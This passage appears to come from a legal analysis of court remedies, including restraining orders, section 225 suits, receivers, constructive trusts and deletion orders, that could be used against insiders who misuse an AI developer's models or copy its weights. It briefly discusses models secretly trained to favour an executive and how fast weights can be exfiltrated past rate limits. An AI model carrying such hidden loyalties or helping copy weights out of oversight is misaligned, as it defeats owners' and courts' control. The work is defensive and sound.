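This case moved about as fast as a contested case can, and National Amusements still acted before the hearing, because it had two days' warning and needed only signatures. An insider with administrator rights over an AI developer's systems would need only a few commands to act. A plaintiff who has to give notice should therefore ask for an interim freeze when the judge schedules the hearing. A developer could also ban written consents in its charter, so that insiders with a majority of the votes would have to call a meeting to change the bylaws.

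Bouchard refused the restraining order because he thought the court could undo whatever Redstone did. That reasoning would help a plaintiff in a dispute over model weights, because no court can be sure of recovering every copy of a file. It would hurt a plaintiff who wanted to stop founders from replacing a developer's directors, because a court can reinstate directors, although the new directors might have dismissed the security staff by then.

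### Orders to refrain and orders to act

Judges grant orders that forbid an action more readily than orders that require one. A TRO is meant to preserve the status quo. A defendant who has to pause for ten days can usually resume afterwards, but one who has to hand over a secret or retrain a model may not be able to undo it if the plaintiff turns out to be wrong. When an order requires action, the judge would also have to decide whether the defendant had done enough to comply. These concerns lie behind the *C&J Energy* rule, which limits orders requiring action before trial.

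Some orders both forbid and require action. An order not to destroy messages may require someone to switch off automatic deletion, which Cloudflare's directors failed to do.

A defendant's earlier promises also make it easier to get an order requiring action. On August 28, 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had taken a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied its confidential files. Judge Rita Lin granted a TRO five days later, on September 2, after a holiday weekend. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer conceded early in the hearing that the judge would issue the order.

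Li had signed a confidentiality agreement, and Lin's order required him to take certain steps as well as prohibiting others (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery*, 2025). He had three business days to surrender his personal devices and passwords for a forensic examination of up to 14 days. He also had to answer written questions within seven days and testify within ten. The order barred him from deleting anything relevant, using xAI's confidential information or working on generative AI for a competitor until xAI confirmed that his copies were gone. Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reports that he also could not discuss AI technology with his new employer. The order ran for 35 days, partly because both sides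 agreed to the date.

Li also faced a criminal investigation, and his lawyer worried that some of the terms could force him to incriminate himself. Lin gave him one day to identify which terms he would refuse for that reason and asked both sides for written arguments by September 8. She saw no such problem with the terms that only told him what not to do. An executive accused of plotting to seize power would probably raise the same objection, and a plaintiff who needed his passwords could lose a week or more. An order barring him from the company's systems would not depend on his cooperation if someone else could shut off his access.

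### Security at a company worth hundreds of billions

Like a preliminary injunction, a TRO requires security, usually a bond. A wrongly restrained defendant can recover no more than that amount, so the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Guzzetta v. Service Corporation of Westover Hills* (2010) that the judge should set the bond high enough to cover a reasonable estimate of the damage a wrongful order could cause.

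Bond amounts vary widely. In *DG BF, LLC v. Michael Ray, et al* (2022), a dispute over a company's financing, a Delaware Court of Chancery judge set a bond of $100,000, and the parties then failed to agree on the wording of the order or the type of bond. In *Gimbel v. Signal Companies* (1974), a stockholder sued on behalf of a conglomerate to stop it from selling its oil business for $480 million. The judge granted a preliminary injunction on condition that the stockholder post $25 million, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amount, according to LexPlug's *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc*.

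That bond was about 5% of the price. The same share of a $30 billion transaction by an AI developer would be $1.5 billion. Judges base the bond on the likely loss rather than the size of the deal, so the real figure might be far lower, but most stockholders could not raise even a small part of $1.5 billion.

An order that stopped work would also be expensive. If a TRO halted all training on 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, the company would lose $4.8 million of computing time a day, or $48 million over ten days. A pension fund might be able to post a bond that large, but an engineer with a few thousand shares could not.

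A narrow order keeps the bond low, because an executive who denies any plan to copy the weights can hardly claim that an order not to copy them will hurt him. Lin's order against Li required no security. The parties can also agree to an order and argue about the bond afterwards. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. George Farley and AnneMarieCo., LLC* (2018), Vice Chancellor Tamika Montgomery-Reeves ruled on the amount 25 days after the court entered an agreed order.

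### Emergency orders in derivative suits

A stockholder suing on the company's behalf can ask for a TRO before the court rules on demand futility, meaning whether it would have been futile to ask the board to act first. Rule 65 doesn't require the judge to wait for that ruling, which can take months. The *Gimbel* injunction came in a derivative suit. Stockholders of the casino company Caesars World sued derivatively in federal court in New Jersey and asked for a TRO on December 22, 1981. Judge Brotman refused it on December 28 in *Stephen and Penny Wetter, et al*. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, recommends letting stockholders sue before making a demand on the board when waiting would irreparably injure the company, as long as they make the demand promptly afterward.

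It is less clear how closely a Delaware judge would look at the board before granting the order. The judge would probably treat demand futility as part of the claim and ask whether the stockholder had a colorable argument that enough directors were compromised. In the earlier example of a nine-member board, the stockholder could disqualify four directors and needed a fifth. One director's old friendship with the chief executive might make the argument plausible enough for a TRO, even though the complaint would probably fail later. But the order would be hard to extend, because at the preliminary injunction stage the stockholder would have to show a reasonable probability of disqualifying that director.

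Some states make stockholders wait 90 days after a written demand before suing. They can sue sooner if waiting would cause irreparable injury, but judges do not apply this exception automatically. A North Carolina stockholder sued to stop a merger without waiting, arguing that the vote would take place before the 90 days ran out. According to the NC Business Litigation Report, the court held that this was not irreparable harm, because stockholders were entitled to vote and he could campaign against the deal. A stockholder with evidence that an executive was about to copy the model weights would have a much stronger case, since stockholders would not get to vote on the copying.

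### A draft order for suspected misuse of models

Suppose an engineer swears that a developer's chief executive has ordered an unapproved training run and asked for a copy of its strongest model. A plaintiff could propose an order like this, lasting ten days or until the preliminary injunction hearing, whichever comes first:

1. Nobody may delete or alter records of who used the models in Schedule A, which training jobs ran or which files moved. The company must switch off automatic deletion of these records and of work messages.
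2. The people in Schedule B may not use the company's systems. The head of security must suspend their accounts and access keys, and any AI agents running under them, by 6 p.m. today.
3. Nobody may copy or move the weights of the models in Schedule A out of the storage systems listed there.
4. Nobody may start a training job on the clusters in Schedule C without written approval from the independent directors. The company must save and pause the job named there. Other jobs may continue.
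5. The head of security must file a sworn report by noon tomorrow on how the company has carried out each term.

Most of these terms forbid something, and the rest require small steps that the company can reverse. The plaintiff would have to file the schedules with the order, because a judge can't define the forbidden acts by referring to an unattached document. The plaintiff could ask the court to keep the schedules confidential, since a list of clusters and storage systems would be useful to thieves.

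| Term | Could a judge check it within a day? |
|---|---|
| Suspend named accounts | Largely. Security staff can show that the accounts are disabled, though an insider may have others under different names. |
| Preserve logs | Partly. An expert can confirm that deletion is off and take a copy, but may not be able to tell what somebody erased earlier. |
| No new training on named clusters | Partly. Job lists and power use show whether the chips are busy, but not what a running job is teaching a model. |
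| No transfer of weights | No. Network records may reveal a large transfer, but not a copy made last month or carried out on a drive. |

A recent order against OpenAI is a close parallel to suspending accounts. On April 13, 2026, a California judge ordered the company to keep a user's ChatGPT account locked until May 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The woman who accused him of stalking her had sued the week before. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so it only had to keep the suspension in place. Checking for copied weights would take much longer than suspending accounts. In the xAI case, Lin allowed up to 14 days to examine one engineer's devices and accounts, and a frontier developer has far more storage to search.

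Judges have no technical staff, so they would depend on whoever wrote the report. If the head of security answers to the chief executive, the plaintiff should propose an outside expert in its first filing and ask the judge to give that person read-only access the same evening. The plaintiff should also send the order to the company's cloud providers and data-centre operators, who must not help an insider get around the order once they know about it. These firms have records of network traffic and power use that the insiders can't edit.

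## Contested control: summary proceedings, status quo orders and receivers

A company's staff, banks and cloud providers can obey a court order only if they know who speaks for the company. If an AI developer's board dismisses the chief executive and he says the vote was invalid, two people may claim to run the company, and each may tell the security team to lock the other out. Section 225 of Delaware's corporation statute provides a lawsuit for this situation. While the case is pending, a judge can issue a status quo order limiting what the company's managers may do. In rare cases, a judge can put a neutral person in charge instead.

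### Who holds the office: section 225

The Court of Chancery may decide whether any election, appointment, removal or resignation of a director or officer was valid, according to the text of section 225 on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. If more than one person claims the same office, the judge may decide who is entitled to it. The judge can also make the company produce relevant records and order an election if no valid one took place.

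Stockholders, sitting directors and people who claim to be directors can bring the suit, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. An officer can sue only over his or her own position. In a corporation without stock, such as a nonprofit, the members can sue. The statute gives the claim to these people personally, so they don't have to show that asking the board to sue would have been futile. If insiders forced a director off the board for asking questions, the director could go straight to court. The statute covers only Delaware corporations, so it does not apply to SpaceX, xAI's parent.

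The judge decides who validly holds office and very little else. Fox Rothschild explains that breaches of fiduciary duty usually fall outside the case unless they affect that question. In *Zhou v. Deng* (2022), which Morris James summarises, the court said it could consider whether fraud, deceit or breach of contract had tainted a removal, though it upheld the removals. So if a chief executive won a board election by lying to stockholders, the lie would be relevant, but his misuse of an AI model would not be unless it had affected the vote.

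Lawyers call the suit an in rem proceeding, meaning it concerns a thing (here, the office) and not anyone's personal liability. The plaintiff can serve the papers on the company's registered agent in Delaware, which counts as service on everyone who claims the office. A rival therefore can't stall the case by staying abroad. But a plaintiff who also wants damages needs a separate suit.

The judge may first have to decide who owns the stock. In a case described by Delaware Litigation (2026), a man named Berg relied on written consents instead of a stockholder meeting. The court found that he had fabricated documents and had not proved that he was a stockholder, so the consents were invalid and he had no standing to sue.

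These suits move quickly because a company can't function for long while nobody knows who may sign its contracts. They can reach trial within 90 days of the complaint, or sooner in urgent cases (McNally, 2017, *Be Careful What You Ask For in a Section 225 Case*). The decision can take longer. *Dalby v. Kastner* went to trial in less than three months (Delaware Litigation, 2025), but the judge issued his 100-page opinion on August 29, 2025, about six months after the suit began. He found that a board faction, which had the help of the company's own lawyer and money, had not validly ousted a fellow director.

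Even a narrow case can last most of a year. On January 5, 2026, stockholders of Xonar, a private security technology company, signed written consents removing Gregory Freiberg from the board. He sued, arguing that they did not hold a majority. On January 27 the company's side obtained consents from two more stockholders. Chancellor McCormick limited the case to two issues and held the trial on written evidence, as Abner explains in *Chancery Counts Later-Obtained Written Consents In Lieu of a Meeting*. She ruled against Freiberg on September 15, more than eight months after the first consents. She reasoned that stockholders have 60 days to collect consents and that a lawsuit does not end that period, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Chancery Counts Stockholder Consents Obtained Post-Litigation In Majority Vote Removing Director* (2026). A faction that finds enough votes in that time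 can therefore fix a defective removal while the removed director is suing over it.

A separate part of section 225 lets a judge remove a director for disloyalty, but only after a felony conviction connected to the director's duties or an earlier judgment that the director was disloyal. The company, or a stockholder suing derivatively, must then bring a new action and show that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. Removing an insider this way would take two cases, and the first could last years.

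### Status quo orders

A party can ask for a status quo order as soon as it files a section 225 suit. The two sides often agree on the terms within days, since each fears what the other might do. If they disagree, the party seeking the order must make roughly the same showing as for a temporary restraining order, and a judge can hear the dispute just as quickly.

The usual order lets the company carry on its ordinary business but forbids major changes unless the other side consents or receives notice. These terms would leave gaps at an AI developer:

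| Typical term | What it could miss at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| No new shares and no changes to the bylaws | A change to who may use the strongest model |
| No sale of major assets | A copy of the weights, since the company would still have the original |
| No hiring or dismissal of senior officers | The replacement of security engineers, who are not officers |
| No transactions outside the ordinary course of business | A large training run, which is ordinary business for the company |

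A plaintiff would therefore have to ask the judge to restrict training runs, copies of the weights and changes to access by name.

Judges try not to let the challenger use such an order to run the company. On October 26, 2026, the Court of Chancery ruled on a request to restrain Empery Digital, a listed company that holds Bitcoin, during its fight with an activist investor over a board seat. Rutz (2026) reports in *Empery Faces Limited Restrictions In ATG Proxy Fight* that Empery must give the investor five business days' notice before certain major actions. The court refused broader limits that could have given the investor outsized influence over the company.

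Notice would help a plaintiff at an AI developer only if the insiders gave it honestly. During a section 225 suit over Trans-Resources, a chemicals company, the court ordered the parties not to tamper with company records. The founder, Arie Genger, then had the unused space on the company's server wiped, permanently destroying deleted files that experts might have recovered. The court held him in contempt in 2009.

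### Custodians and receivers

A judge who does not trust either side can appoint an outsider to run the company. Section 226's heading on Justia, a legal site, refers to appointing a custodian or receiver "on deadlock or for other cause," but the causes are few. A judge can act when divided stockholders fail to elect new directors, when a deadlocked board threatens the business with irreparable injury and the stockholders can't break the deadlock, or when the company has abandoned its business. A custodian normally keeps the company going rather than selling it off. Under section 291, creditors and stockholders can ask for a receiver if the company is insolvent.

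Chancery judges also have a general power to appoint a receiver for a solvent company. They use it only for fraud, gross mismanagement or other extreme circumstances, when the company faces an imminent danger of great loss that nothing else can prevent. An executive's use of a developer's models against its owners would meet that test, but the plaintiff would need strong proof, and the judge would first consider whether a narrower order was enough.

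The best-known recent custodianship of a profitable company arose from a deadlock between the founders of TransPerfect, a translation business, who owned it in almost equal parts and had been fighting for years. One of them sued in 2014. In August 2015 Chancellor Bouchard ordered a custodian to sell the company, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in February 2017.

A custodian would have a large advantage over an injunction, which forbids only the acts that the plaintiff thought to list, because a custodian can respond to whatever comes up by suspending accounts, replacing the head of security or bringing in people to examine the models. But custodians are usually lawyers or former judges, so this one would need technical staff whom the insiders had not chosen. The judge could give the custodian control only over access to the models, which would be easier to justify than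 handing over the whole company.

### OpenAI, 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. The board appointed one interim chief executive on Friday and another on Sunday night. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed in principle that Altman would return under a new board that included only one of the four directors who had dismissed him.

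Altman could have sued under section 225 instead, because he claimed two offices that the board had taken from him. The judge would have asked whether the directors had held a proper meeting, whether all six had received the notice the bylaws required, and whether directors could remove a fellow director. At an ordinary Delaware company, normally only stockholders can remove a director, but a nonprofit's bylaws can give the board that power. If Altman had refused to leave, a director could have sued under section 225 to confirm his replacement.

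The judge would not have decided whether Altman had been candid, because a board can dismiss a chief executive without a good reason. Objecting that the vote was a surprise might not have helped him much either. In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development* (2014), directors planned a chief executive's removal in secret and misled him about the meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court held that such deception makes a board's decision open to challenge but not automatically void. The executive lost because he had gone along with his removal before suing.

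A judge might have heard a request for a status quo order on Monday or Tuesday if somebody had filed on Friday night. A trial would have been weeks away at best, and the dispute was over by Wednesday. A ruling for the board might also have achieved little, because no judge could have ordered 700 people to keep working at the company. The threat of staff leaving would carry less weight at a developer whose AI systems did most of the work. Control would then depend more on who could direct the data centres, and cloud providers would have good reason to follow a judge's ruling on who the chief executive was.

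### Hollinger International v. Black

Hollinger International owned the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Daily Telegraph*. In January 2004, Conrad Black controlled about 73% of its votes through a Canadian holding company, though his economic stake was about 30%. He had resigned as chief executive the previous November over payments the company said he was not entitled to, and had agreed to support the board's search for a buyer. Instead he secretly negotiated to sell the holding company, and with it control of the newspapers, to the Barclay brothers, two British businessmen.

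Other directors formed a committee to resist the sale. On January 23 Black used his votes to rewrite the bylaws, abolishing the committee and requiring unanimous board approval for major decisions. The committee adopted a poison pill, also called a rights plan, and the company sued on January 26. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine heard testimony from Black in February and ruled on February 26, 31 days after the suit began.

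Strine blocked the sale, upheld the rights plan and struck down the new bylaws. Black had the votes to adopt the bylaws, and they broke no statute, but Strine held that he had adopted them for an inequitable purpose. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2005. This was an ordinary fiduciary and contract case, not a section 225 suit. The ruling gives a board reason to think that it can get a controlling stockholder's bylaws struck down within weeks. Bouchard assumed the same when he refused to restrain CBS's controlling stockholder in 2018.

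It helped the company that a majority of its directors opposed Black, that they could sue in its name, and that his plan plainly broke an agreement he had signed. Black also needed buyers, who would not complete the purchase against a court order, but an insider who wanted an AI model for his own use would not need a buyer.

### The U.S. Institute of Peace

Congress established the U.S. Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation. In 2025 the Trump administration and the institute's former leaders fought in federal court in Washington over who lawfully ran it.

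| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 14 | The White House dismisses most of the board, and the remaining members replace the institute's president |
| March 18 | The institute and several dismissed board members sue |
| March 19 | Judge Beryl Howell refuses a temporary restraining order |
| Late March | The new leaders dismiss most of the staff and transfer the headquarters to a federal agency |
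| May 19 | Howell rules that the removals, and the actions that followed from them, were void |
| June 27 | An appeals court suspends her ruling while it considers the government's appeal |

The government argued that the institute exercises executive power, so the president may remove its directors at will. The plaintiffs replied that the institute is not part of the executive branch and that Congress allowed removal only on specified grounds. Howell agreed with the plaintiffs, but the appeals court thought the government was likely to win on this point. The former leaders regained the building in May and lost it again after the June order.

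Whichever side was right, the people in control in March could act on a large scale before any final ruling, and they took most of their actions within two weeks of the court refusing early relief. A court can transfer a building back, and an employer can rehire staff who are still available. But if the institute had held model weights, two weeks would have been long enough to copy them.

### Empery Digital and Better.com in 2026

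Both 2026 contests took place at listed companies, and the lawyers on each side knew that speed mattered. At Empery, the investor ATG nominated nine candidates for the board on February 26. The directors rejected all nine a month later, saying ATG had not disclosed a bet against Bitcoin and links with another stockholder. ATG sued on April 2, before the annual meeting, so the dispute was over who could stand for election.

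After a three-day trial, Will (2026) ruled in *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Ryan Lane* on August 28 that the candidates could stand for election. She thought the evidence supported some of the directors' suspicions, but Empery's bylaws did not require the disclosures they wanted. To save time, she decided only the claims that affected the election and left the rest for later.

The Court of Chancery refused Empery permission for an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Empery Digital Loses Bid To Appeal Proxy Fight Ruling In Del*, but the Delaware Supreme Court took the case and heard argument on October 7. It upheld the ruling less than a week before the October 14 meeting (Rutz, 2026).

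The courts met the deadline, but the business changed a great deal in the five months before the trial ruling. Empery's directors delayed the annual meeting, agreed to invest $65 million in an AI data centre and sold about half of the company's remaining Bitcoin. ATG asked the judge to reopen nominations because of the new strategy, but she found this unnecessary, since ATG's candidates would be on the ballot anyway. Stockholders could still vote the directors out, but any new board would take over after these changes.

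The directors of Better Home & Finance, the online mortgage lender known as Better.com, dismissed founder Vishal Garg as chief executive on August 3, 2026. They cited losses of more than $1.5 billion since 2022, according to The Indian Express' *US company CEO who fired 900 employees over Zoom call* (2026). Garg remained a director and the largest stockholder, and he soon began collecting written consents to remove five other directors. The company asked a federal court in New York to stop him for at least 30 days, claiming that he had sought votes without filing the disclosures that securities law requires. On August 24 a special committee appointed by the board unanimously opposed giving him any continuing operating role (Inman, 2026).

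Garg sued in the Court of Chancery on August 25, but he challenged a rights plan the company had adopted five days earlier, not his dismissal, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Better's $15 Million Offer To Garg Complicates Its Case Against Him*. On August 28 the federal judge refused to halt his campaign because the company had not shown irreparable harm, according to Garg's press release *True Better CEO Vishal Garg Moves Forward* (2026). RISMedia's *Court Report* (2026) says that an independent inspector's preliminary count on October 2 put Garg's support above 52%, and that the company withdrew its challenge on October 5, nine weeks after his dismissal. No judge appears to have ruled on who should run the company. Garg's published plan was to replace the five directors and hire an interim chief executive from an advisory firm.

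A board can dismiss a founder in an afternoon, but a founder who can gather a majority of the votes may replace the board within a couple of months. In those weeks, the directors of an AI developer could suspend the founder's accounts, preserve the logs and have outsiders examine the models. They would be wise to give the results to an independent trust or a state attorney general before the founder's new directors could stop the work. At Anthropic, where a trust generally elects most of the board, the founders could not use stockholders' votes to do what Garg did.

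### An undisputed title, or a loyal model

A section 225 suit is useful only if someone can dispute the insider's right to office. The insiders best placed to misuse a developer's models may be those with the clearest right to their jobs, such as a founder whose own votes elected the board. If a stockholder sued such a founder under section 225, the founder would win, and the judge would not consider what he had done with the models.

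The directors could also win the suit and still not control the company's AI. Suppose a board dismisses a chief executive who has secretly trained a model to favour him, and a judge confirms the dismissal two months later. The directors can then instruct the staff, read the records and sue him in the company's name. But the model may already be writing the company's code and running in its customers' systems, and it would still favour him. The trial would have dealt with notices, quorums and votes, so the directors might not know they should examine the model.

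## Constructive trusts over model weights

A ruling on who lawfully runs a company does not return property an insider has taken. To get it back, a plaintiff can ask for a constructive trust, which treats the person holding wrongly obtained property as holding it for whoever is entitled to it. Delaware judges have imposed such trusts on shares, cash, vehicles and part of a house, but apparently never on model weights.

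A constructive trust works poorly for model weights. An insider can copy them in minutes, and the company that gets them back may be one he controls. The remedy is much stronger against a business he has built with the model, because he can't copy its shares.

### What the plaintiff must prove

Under the Delaware Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Adams v. Jankouskas*, a judge can impose a constructive trust when someone's fraudulent, unfair or unconscionable conduct has unjustly enriched him at the expense of a person to whom he owed a duty. The plaintiff must also point to specific property or its identifiable proceeds, as Vice Chancellor Lori Will explained in *Enhabit, Inc. v. Nautic Partners IX, L.P.* (2024).

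Tracing means following value from one asset into another. Suppose an executive copies an AI developer's weights and sells them for $50 million. He buys a house with $10 million and gambles the rest away. The developer can claim the house, but it has only an ordinary creditor's claim for the other $40 million. In one Delaware Court of Chancery case, relatives had taken money out of a trust. The judge traced it to two vehicles and an 8.3% share of a house, and imposed a constructive trust on each.

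A constructive trust requires the holder only to transfer the property to its rightful owner, not to manage it for someone else as a real trustee would. The Delaware Supreme Court held this in the leading case, *Hogg v. Walker* (1993), a dispute over $8,000. It also held that the duty dates from the wrongful act, even if a judge recognises it years later.

A constructive trust can be worth far more than damages. The company gets any increase in the property's value since the wrongdoer took it, and comes ahead of his creditors if he goes bankrupt, because the law treats the property as never having been fully his. Will (2025), in *Enhabit, Inc. et al. v. Nautic Partners IX, L.P. et al*, noted an exception for someone who buys the property in good faith, without knowing about the wrong. A company the wrongdoer set up to hold the property has much less protection. In *B.A.S.S. Group v. Coastal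 Supply*, a Delaware Court of Chancery judge ruled for an employer that claimed property held by a former employee's company, although the company's other owner appeared to be innocent.

### Freezing the property before trial

Judges normally impose a constructive trust only after a trial. The *Enhabit* plaintiffs sued in 2022, won in December 2024 and received the order setting up the trust in May 2025. A plaintiff who needs to keep property where it is in the meantime has to seek other relief, such as a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction against selling, moving or copying it. In an extreme case, a judge can appoint a receiver to hold it.

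Claiming a constructive trust can make an early freeze easier to get. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal judges cannot freeze a defendant's assets just to ensure he can pay damages later. That limit does not apply in the same way when the plaintiff claims the assets themselves.

Shares are fairly easy to freeze because Delaware law treats stock in a Delaware corporation as located in Delaware, wherever the owner lives, and a judge can order the corporation not to record a transfer. Model weights are harder to freeze because nobody keeps a register of who holds them.

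In extraordinary circumstances, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a judge send law enforcement officers to seize property without warning the defendant, if the seizure is necessary to stop a trade secret from spreading. The applicant must show that the defendant would evade an ordinary order and would hide, move or destroy the material if warned. The court then keeps what the officers seized and must hold a hearing within seven days.

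Judges rarely grant these seizures, but a drive full of stolen weights in an executive's home would be a good case for one. Seizing a copy in a foreign data centre would be much harder. Only the owner of the trade secret can apply, so if the insiders ran the company, a stockholder would first have to persuade a judge to let them act on the company's behalf.

### Guth v. Loft and the Pepsi shares

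Delaware's best-known constructive trust over shares arose from a dispute over Pepsi-Cola. Charles Guth was president of Loft, a candy and soda-fountain company, from March 1930 until October 1935, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Loft v. Guth*. During that time he acquired Pepsi, then a failed brand, and built it up with Loft's money, staff and factory.

Loft sued to impose a trust on the Pepsi shares registered to Guth and his family company, and to have them transferred to Loft. The Court of Chancery ruled for Loft in 1938, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in *Guth et al. v. Loft, Inc* (1939) on April 11, three and a half years after Guth left the presidency. The Caselaw Access Project's *Delaware Chancery Reports* list another opinion in the case from 1940.

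The remedy was still valuable after the long wait because Pepsi had become a success and Loft received the shares themselves, not a payment for what the brand was worth when Guth bought it. The two companies merged in 1941 under the Pepsi name.

The justices said the rule was meant to remove temptation by extinguishing "all possibility of profit" from a breach of trust, so Loft's losses did not limit what it could recover. An AI developer could make the same argument against an executive who used its model to build a fortune, even if the developer's sales had not suffered.

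But an executive who returned a copy of a model might still have another. Guth could not keep a copy of his shares, so he lost his vote in Pepsi once the court transferred them.

### Whether weights count as property

The developer's best argument that unreleased weights are property is that they are a trade secret, meaning valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property under the Constitution, at least where state law does. Copyright is a less reliable basis, because American law requires a human author and an automated training process produces the weights. The trade secret argument would not work for a model that anyone can download, because its weights are no longer secret.

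A trade secret gives its owner a right to stop other people from using information, which is different from owning a thing that can be handed to someone else. Bitcoin is closer to a thing, because a holder who transfers a coin can no longer spend it. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, argued in a 2023 report that the law should recognise crypto-tokens as property but that ordinary digital files generally fall outside the same category, because one person's use of a file doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

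A Delaware judge would probably still find a set of weights specific enough for a constructive trust, because the file has fixed contents and a technician can identify an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file.

Judges in Europe have begun to decide what model weights are, but in copyright cases. In November 2025, in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected a claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an unlawful copy of the photographs used to train it. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, she accepted that an "article" in British copyright law can be intangible. But she found that the weights contained no copy of a photograph and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt," as quoted in Sookman (2025), *Copyright infringement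 and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*.

A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights organisation. Mondaq's *AI And Copyright* explains that the court found the company's models did contain song lyrics, because users could get them back almost word for word. The outcomes differed partly because OpenAI's models reproduced the lyrics much more faithfully than Stable Diffusion reproduced Getty's photographs.

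Neither court decided who owns a model. Smith's reasoning could matter to a developer whose insider trained a new model on the old one's output, because the insider could argue that the new weights are a product of the old model but contain no copy of it. She later gave Getty permission to appeal, saying the issue had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

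The location of the weights also mattered. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that they entered the UK only when someone downloaded the model, because the web version ran on servers abroad. Location is less of a problem for a constructive trust, because a Delaware judge can order an executive who is subject to the court to hand over a file wherever he keeps it, though someone abroad may have to cooperate.

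### Retrained and distilled copies

An insider is unlikely to leave the weights unchanged. He could fine-tune them by continuing their training on new data, or use distillation to train a new model to imitate the old one's answers. The more he changes, the harder it is to show that his model came from the company's.

| What the insider has | Evidence linking it to the original | Claim to a trust |
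|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | The same hash | Strong |
| A compressed or fine-tuned copy | The hash differs, but experts can compare the numbers | Strong, though he may deserve credit for his own spending |
| A distilled model | Logs of questions sent to the original, similar answers and mistakes | Arguable, as proceeds of the original |
| A new model whose training code the original wrote | Records of who used the original and for what | Weak over the model, better over profits |

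No Delaware ruling appears to settle the last two cases. The developer would argue that the insider exchanged the developer's property for something new, as a thief does when he buys a house with stolen money. The insider would answer that the original is still on the developer's servers and that he spent his own money on chips and data. When the amount of a remedy is uncertain, Delaware judges resolve some of that uncertainty against a disloyal fiduciary, but the developer would still have to prove that the new model came from its own.

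That proof would depend on records. A log showing that one account had sent the company's model 50 million questions in a month would be good evidence of distillation. If an executive could delete the log, the company might have little evidence beyond a suspicious resemblance between the two models, and many legitimately developed models resemble one another because their developers trained them on similar text.

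### Orders to delete models

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models in several cases about data that the companies obtained or used improperly.

| Company | Year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Deceptive collection of Facebook users' data | The data, and algorithms derived from it |
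| Everalbum, a photo app | 2021 | Misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Models and algorithms developed with users' photos |
| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Collecting children's data without proper parental consent | Models and algorithms built with the data |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Careless use of face recognition to identify suspected shoplifters | Images, and algorithms developed from them |

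Most of the companies agreed to these terms in settlements. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models and had to confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so. Rite Aid also had to tell others to delete what they had received from it. European regulators may be able to go as far. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy authorities, advised that an authority could order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data.

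In some insider cases, deletion would be a better remedy than a constructive trust. A company that recovers a model secretly loyal to its former chief executive may not be able to use it safely. If the insiders still control the company, returning the model would help them, while deletion would at least force them to train another. Before the model is deleted, the judge should have a neutral expert store an encrypted copy, since it may be the best evidence of what the model's makers did.

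The FTC orders are a weak guide to whether deletion would work against someone determined to keep a model. The companies under those orders had ordinary businesses to protect and little reason to hide a copy of a face recognition system. A sworn statement that a model has been deleted is much less reassuring from an executive who has already lied to his board.

### How long a copy takes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, moving it would take about 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours.

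| Connection | Time to move 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |
| Portable drive writing 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes |

Storing each parameter in two bytes would double these times, and compressing it to half a byte would halve them. Transfers often run below the connection's full speed.

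In the CBS case, the court held a hearing two days after the complaint. In that time, a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the weights file 21 times. If a transfer began at 9 a.m., just as a judge received the papers, an order signed at noon would be too late to stop it.

A developer can slow the copying of its weights by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Anthropic described early controls of this kind in May 2025. At 10 megabits per second, copying the weights would take nine days, long enough for security staff to notice the transfer and for a judge to issue a temporary restraining order. The limit would not stop an executive who could have it lifted or who could plug a drive into the right machine, so more than one person should have to approve any change, and the approvers should not all report to him.

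An insider who copied the weights could also keep them easily. One server with eight recent AI chips has enough memory to hold a terabyte of weights, so he could run a few copies of the model without a data centre. But he would need a great many chips to run the millions of copies that Forethought's researchers imagine. A judge is far more likely to be able to find and control a large data centre than a single file, so a plaintiff should ask for an order covering the computing power as well as the weights.

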